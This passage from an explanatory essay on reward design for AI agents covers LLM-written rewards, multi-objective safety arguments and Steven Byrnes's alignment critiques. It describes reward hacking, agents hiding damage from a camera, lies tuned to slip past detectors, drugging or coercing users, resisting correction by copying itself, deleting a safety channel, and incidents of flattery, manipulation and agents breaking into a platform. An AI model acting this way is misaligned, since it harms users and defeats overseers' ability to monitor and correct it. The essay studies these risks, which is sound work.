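Shi and Knox support the procedure with proofs but report no experiments. The procedure also depends on correct answers. If a passenger who values an hour at $40 mistakenly refuses to pay $32, every later question will be about amounts below $32, and the procedure will settle just under $32 without any contradiction to reveal the mistake. Shi and Knox consider the absence of conflicting answers an advantage, but a conflict could also help a designer notice an error. Because the result is a weighted sum, it would never select the taxi policy that serves both halves of the city in the earlier example.

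### Rewards that programs write

A language model can take over much of this work. The simplest method is to describe the task to the model and ask it for a reward function. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests this method with Gemini 3 on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. Its agreement score runs from −1 to 1 and is the same kind used in Muslimani's study.

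For an insulin controller meant to minimise health risks, the model's reward functions scored 0.16 without a description of the objective, 0.27 with a realistic one and 0.21 with a very detailed one based on the true reward's code. These differences are well within the margin of error, so the description had no clear effect. But in one of the traffic tasks, where the only aim was a high average speed, the detailed description raised the score from 0.67 to 1.

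The researchers then tried an indirect method. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discussed which features to measure. Another model read the description and chose between imagined outcomes, and the method fitted weights to its choices. On the insulin task, this raised the score to 0.85 with the realistic description and 0.84 with the detailed one. It did better than direct prompting on most tasks but worse on one of the traffic tasks. A person still had to write a good description, which the model could evidently use to compare outcomes but not to set weights directly.

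Eureka also tests its rewards. It prompts a language model to write several reward functions, trains an agent on each, and then prompts the model to improve the best one. In one round on a button-pressing task, the agents trained on eight different rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six systems of this kind and tests 30 ideas for improving them. Only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as giving the language model a summary of the results. The researchers then tried 24 combinations of simple features and arrived at a system that beat almost all the published ones. They concluded that searching worked better than trusting their intuitions about how to design rewards.

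However, high scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched videos of simulated humanoid robots that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and all nine moved in ways they found unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Another robot, which had learned to scratch a patient's itch, scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

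These systems are solving a problem that Singh, Lewis and Barto described in 2009. They distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which a designer judges the result. The best reward R* is the one that produces the agent with the highest expected fitness:

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

Here A(R) is the agent that results from training on R, and F is its fitness. The best R can differ from F. For example, a reward for approaching an object, touching it and lifting it might teach a robot to pick things up sooner than a reward for success alone, even if the designer cares only about success.

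Singh and colleagues searched for R by trying every candidate in a small set, and in 2010 Niekum and colleagues evolved reward functions written as short programs. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues developed a way to learn the reward while the agent learns from it. Their method works like the one Veeriah and colleagues used to discover useful predictions, but it adjusts the reward so that the agent's next update raises F more. This takes much less experience than training a new agent for every candidate, but it needs a fitness whose slope the program can estimate.

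All these methods need F, a function that scores the agent's performance. *RDA* (2026), which describes a system that designs rewards from instructions, includes F in its definition of the problem, as a score of how well the agent followed the instruction. The system uses a vision model to judge progress from images, but images can't always show what matters. In the humanoid and patient-care tasks of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, even human judgements based on video agreed only weakly with the benchmark scores.

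The fitness function F is easier to write than the reward R in one respect, because F doesn't have to help the agent learn. "The patient is clean and unhurt" could serve as F even if an untrained robot would never achieve it by chance. But F has to be more complete, since a search over many rewards will find whatever F leaves out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests limiting the damage by having the agent treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer was thinking of grass and gravel, a robot should be cautious on ice instead of assuming that ice is harmless because the reward doesn't mention it.

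### What evolution had to specify

Evolution also searched for rewards, and nobody had to write its fitness function, because animals whose signals worked well left more descendants. The signals still seem to have needed a great deal of specification. In Asterisk, Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone takes this as a sign that much of evolution's innovation went into the steering subsystem.

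The bitter lesson and Byrnes's reply are compatible in this case. Evolution, a general search judged only by its final outcome, produced specialised signals that let each animal learn from a few mistakes, but the search used up an enormous number of lives.

An engineer can run a similar search in simulation, where failures do little harm, but still needs a fitness function. Evolution had no intended result, so a liking for sweet things only had to be good enough most of the time. Rats therefore also like saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy. Someone who wants a robot to look after patients has a particular result in mind, and has to describe it well enough for a program to detect it.

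The engineer could instead try to copy the signals that evolved in the brain. Byrnes thinks the brain calculates its main reward from pain, sweet tastes, hunger and probably hundreds of other inputs, but nobody yet knows the formula.

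## Whether many signals make an agent safer

Some researchers think the safety benefits of specifying many signals justify the extra work. Vamplew and colleagues likened the pebble-collecting agent in *Reward is enough* to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips.

### The case for separate objectives

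Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that maximises one number without limit will sacrifice whatever the number leaves out.
2. People care about many things, disagree about them and change their minds, so nobody will get the trade-off right at the first attempt.
3. If the objectives reach the agent separately, people can limit some of them, see what the agent gave up for what, and change the trade-off later.
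4. Designers should therefore keep the objectives separate.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Vamplew and colleagues propose that the agent learn a set of policies, each best for a different trade-off between objectives. An overseer picks one, reviews the results and can switch to another without retraining the agent. If the objectives omit something that matters, the designers add an objective for it and train the agent again.

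Keeping objectives separate could also let an agent detect when it needs human help. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose controller has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the controller keeps these objectives separate, it can detect that the right trade-off is uncertain, then call a person or shut down. If there is no time for either, it can act and report the decision for review.

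Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, say that an agent with a separate reward for each objective could explain its decisions better. It might report that it went left because this halved the risk of hitting someone and took only a few seconds longer. An agent that received only a combined score couldn't recover the separate figures for risk and time from that score.

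The case that many signals make an agent safer rests mostly on argument, but a few experiments are relevant. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that in their work on reducing side effects, finding a safe policy for some problems took much more tuning with a single objective than with several. Kim's two-legged robot fell far less often once it had a separate reward component for staying upright. In both cases, the designers already knew which harm they wanted to avoid and could measure it.

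### What a threshold can and can't prevent

Suppose a pebble-collecting robot must also protect the beach, and a camera measures the damage. One version maximises a weighted sum, pebbles − 5 × recorded damage. Another collects as many pebbles as it can while keeping recorded damage to 10 or less.

| Plan | Pebbles | Real damage | Recorded damage | Weighted sum | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
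| Walk along the beach | 100 | 1 | 1 | 95 | Yes |
| Use a digger on the beach | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 7,500 | No |
| Use a digger behind the dunes | 8,000 | 500 | 0 | 8,000 | Yes |

If the robot knows only the first two plans, the limit works better. Under the weighted sum, enough pebbles can outweigh a ruined beach, whereas the limit makes the robot walk. But once the robot learns that the camera can't see behind the dunes, it digs there under either rule. Raising the weight to 1,000 doesn't help, and lowering the limit to zero rules out walking but still allows digging behind the dunes.

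Capping the main objective helps more. If pebbles beyond the first 100 are worth nothing, the weighted sum is 95 for walking and 100 for digging behind the dunes. The advantage of hiding the damage falls from 7,905 points to 5, and the effort of moving the digger might cancel it out. Animals' needs are often capped in this way, since a full animal gains little from more food. But a scalar reward can include the same cap, and so give the same protection, if the robot keeps count of its pebbles.

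An agent with separate objectives still has to rank plans. In Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's design, the agent receives a reward vector and a utility function, which it uses to turn the vector into a single number. They recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They answer that where the conversion happens matters, because people can inspect and change a utility function that the agent applies to separate predictions.

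This is an advantage for oversight, but only if the predictions describe what people care about. The overseer of the pebble robot would see 8,000 pebbles and no damage, and would have no reason to choose another policy. Each new channel is also another measurement for the agent to exploit. Language models trained on rubrics learned to satisfy many separate criteria while their answers got worse overall. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, and they don't claim that their approach would guarantee control. They argue that it would at least be more transparent than a single objective.

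### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose using many signals but keeping a scalar reward. They object to training AI on people's judgements of its actions, because an AI trained this way can't discover a strategy that people underrate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened as a result of the actions. For example, someone who has eaten a cake is a better source of reward than an expert who has only read the recipe.

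A neural network would combine the signals according to what the user wants. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or on an exam result if the user asks to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction would train this network, and the reward it sets would train the agent. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, and hope that a little human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning.

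Silver and Sutton think an agent would be safer if people's concerns could change its reward. In their example, people's worry about a paperclip factory would change the reward before the factory consumed the Earth. They also expect the time needed for real-world experiments to slow any self-improvement. They acknowledge that agents working independently for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

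Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a capable agent could exploit every one of these signals. To put numbers on two of his examples, suppose the reward for fitness is

steps / 1,000 + hours of sleep

When the reward is thousands of steps plus hours of sleep, a day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 16. If the agent attaches the user's step counter to a paint shaker that produces 100,000 steps, the reward rises to 108. The user complains and the network stops counting steps, but the agent can still double its remaining reward by drugging the user to sleep for 16 hours. If the user's satisfaction also counts, the agent can earn more reward by forcing the user to express satisfaction.

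Byrnes imagines a network that sets the weights for 100 signals. If every combination is dangerous when an agent maximises it, changing the weights only moves the agent around a "100-dimensional snake pit". A constraint, such as requiring no human distress signals, adds one more measurement for the agent to get around.

Silver and Sutton could answer that the user would notice the paint shaker and correct the reward. Byrnes agrees that this kind of trial and error works today, but he thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by behaving well until it has copied itself elsewhere. A reward that covers only the next hour would give the agent less reason to prevent correction, but the agent would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

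The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people can find a good enough reward before agents become able to resist correction. Neither essay reports an experiment on this. Byrnes claims that every combination is dangerous, and supports this with examples and a challenge to propose a better formula. This doesn't prove that no better formula exists. He thinks a solution probably exists but that nobody has found it.

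Silver is meanwhile pursuing the capability side of the programme at Ineffable Intelligence, his London laboratory. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the laboratory aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience.

### Lying and getting caught lying

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may have only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He says neuroscientists likewise study how the brain learns from rewards much more than how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce them.

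His central example is a penalty for lying. A reward function can impose the penalty only when it detects a lie, so in practice it is a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a successful lie gains the agent 2 points and detection costs it 10. With a probability of detection p, the average reward for lying is

2 − 10p

This is −3 if half of all lies are caught and +1 if a tenth are. The agent can avoid the loss by becoming honest or by learning to lie well enough that p falls below 0.2.

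Three independent monitors that each catch half of an agent's lies will together miss only one in eight. If a lie earns 2 points and loses 10 when caught, its average reward is 2 − (7/8 × 10) = −6.75, a strong incentive to stop lying. But a lie that all three miss still earns 2 points, and training will reinforce such lies if the agent can learn which ones they are. Extra monitors make this harder, especially if they miss different kinds of lies, but they don't remove the reward for lies that all of them miss.

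Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to seize power. He thinks almost every reward in the literature is behaviorist, with curiosity as one exception, because a reward for novelty depends on what the agent already knows.

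This prediction concerns future agents that learn mainly through reinforcement. Byrnes considers today's language models less dangerous in this respect because they learn mostly by imitating people. The prediction also depends on how an agent generalises, since one that has been penalised for some lies could become averse to lying in general. Byrnes thinks appearing honest is easier to learn than such an aversion, because an agent that predicts people's reactions already has to keep track of how it comes across.

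### Rewards that depend on thoughts

People sometimes stay honest when nobody could catch them. Byrnes explains this by arguing that some human rewards depend on what a person is thinking. For example, someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased immediately, although nothing outside has changed. In his theory, thought assessors make this possible by feeding learned predictions back into the innate circuits that generate reward.

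Byrnes describes two such rewards. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when they believe a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to be liked and admired, or to imagine it. He suspects that many people briefly imagine how they look to others thousands of times a day, and experience the result as pride. A secret lie can then feel bad because the liar imagines what a friend would think of it. These are hypotheses about the brain that he says need much more experimental work.

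An engineer might imitate such rewards by reading an AI's internal representations and penalising dishonest thoughts. This would penalise lying itself, rather than getting caught, only if the detector were reliable. Byrnes points out in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) that searching for an image that maximises an image classifier's output usually produces nonsense. An AI trained against the detector might similarly learn to think dishonestly in ways that the detector misses.

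In the same essay, Byrnes argues that wanting many different things does not by itself make an AI safe. An AI that wants paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips. In his view, safety depends on whether the AI also has sincere concern for people.

However, one of his own proposals combines two objectives. In an earlier essay, which *Reward Function Design* reproduces, he imagines an AI that makes paperclips. It scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and on how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control, then picks a plan that does well on both. The second score covers the whole course of the plan, so a plan that took power from people and returned it a century later would fail. The proposal depends on the AI having the right concept of control, which a second reward channel doesn't supply by itself.

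### Motives that fit the reward too closely or too loosely

A reward affects an agent's plans through what the agent learns from it. In the kind of agent Byrnes describes, a learned value function evaluates each plan before the agent acts, and the reward corrects the value function afterwards. Byrnes calls this sculpting and thinks it can go wrong in two ways.

With too much sculpting, the agent's motives fit the reward so closely that they include the reward's mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, for instance, the agent may learn that it could kidnap the supervisors' families to get better feedback. Designers could stop updating the agent's motives before it learns this, but the agent will later meet new situations and acquire new concepts, and its earlier motives may no longer apply to them as the designers intended.

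Too little sculpting is especially dangerous for a safety channel. Byrnes's 2026 essay notes that in most designs, a reward component that has never been active has no influence on what the agent wants. If an agent has a separate channel for human distress but nobody became distressed during training, its prediction for that channel may still be zero for every plan. A plan that would terrify people then scores no worse on that channel than any other plan. A sufficiently capable agent could even delete the channel before it first becomes active.

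People do something similar when they refuse an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but they have learned to value a life without addiction and don't let the reward change their minds. Some alcoholics change the reward itself by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Taking it is sensible for the person, but a programmer would have reason to worry if an agent edited its own reward.

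Byrnes uses a thought experiment to ask why people don't gradually become ruthless when nobody is watching. An all-powerful being offers him a button that would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and prevent 100,000 people from getting HIV, and he presses it. Each day the offer gets worse, until the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses even though nobody would find out, but an AI that had repeatedly gained from undetected rule-breaking might accept.

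In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes revises his account of the difference. He had associated this kind of restraint with motives that fit the reward loosely, but he now writes that he overstated the connection. Pausing the updates tends to produce phobias and risk aversion rather than kindness. The aliens are protected because the human reward responds to the belief that they are happy. His argument now depends more on the content of the reward and less on the timing of learning.

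He still sees no clean solution to the dilemma. If he has to choose, he now leans towards continuing to update the agent's motives, as happens with people, and accepting the risk that it exploits errors in the reward. He hopes the agent would use foresight to protect the values it already has. He would also have it study the dangers of more powerful AI and advise people on them before anyone deployed radical new technologies. This would delay some of the situations its training didn't cover.

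Even the two human rewards Byrnes wants to use in AI would need balancing. An AI driven only by Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because it would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible. Approval Reward could counteract this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes, but an AI that mainly wanted approval might lie to get it. Byrnes argues that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should have a useful effect without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what that strength is.

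He also worries that approval keeps people honest partly because they might get caught, a risk that would matter less to a superintelligent AI. He tentatively proposes building an AI that enjoys resolving its own confusion and comes to take pride in telling the truth, even when people dislike it. He currently prefers this plan to the alternatives but expects it to fail.

### Different training signals, different failures

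Language models already learn from several kinds of signal. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), Byrnes argues that each kind encourages a different form of bad behaviour.

| Training signal | Typical failure | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
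| Approval from people | Flattery | GPT-4o, which told users what they wanted to hear |
| Automatic checks, such as software tests | Satisfying the check by any available means | OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| Approval from another language model | Tricking the judge, especially on hard tasks | Models that present poor work as a success |

Combining these signals doesn't necessarily cancel out their faults. Byrnes suggests that a model trained with both automatic checks and AI judges may learn to tell which one it is facing. It could then exploit the literal wording of the checks and try to fool the judges. An overseer who saw only one of these behaviors would get a misleading picture of the model.

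Byrnes bases this on reported incidents, and says that language models are not his main area of expertise. The incidents fit his explanation, but the models differed in more than their training signals. One reader objected that imitation doesn't explain why the Bing chatbot behaved so much worse than other chatbots of its time. A stronger test would be to train copies of the same model on different mixtures of signals and compare how they cheat.
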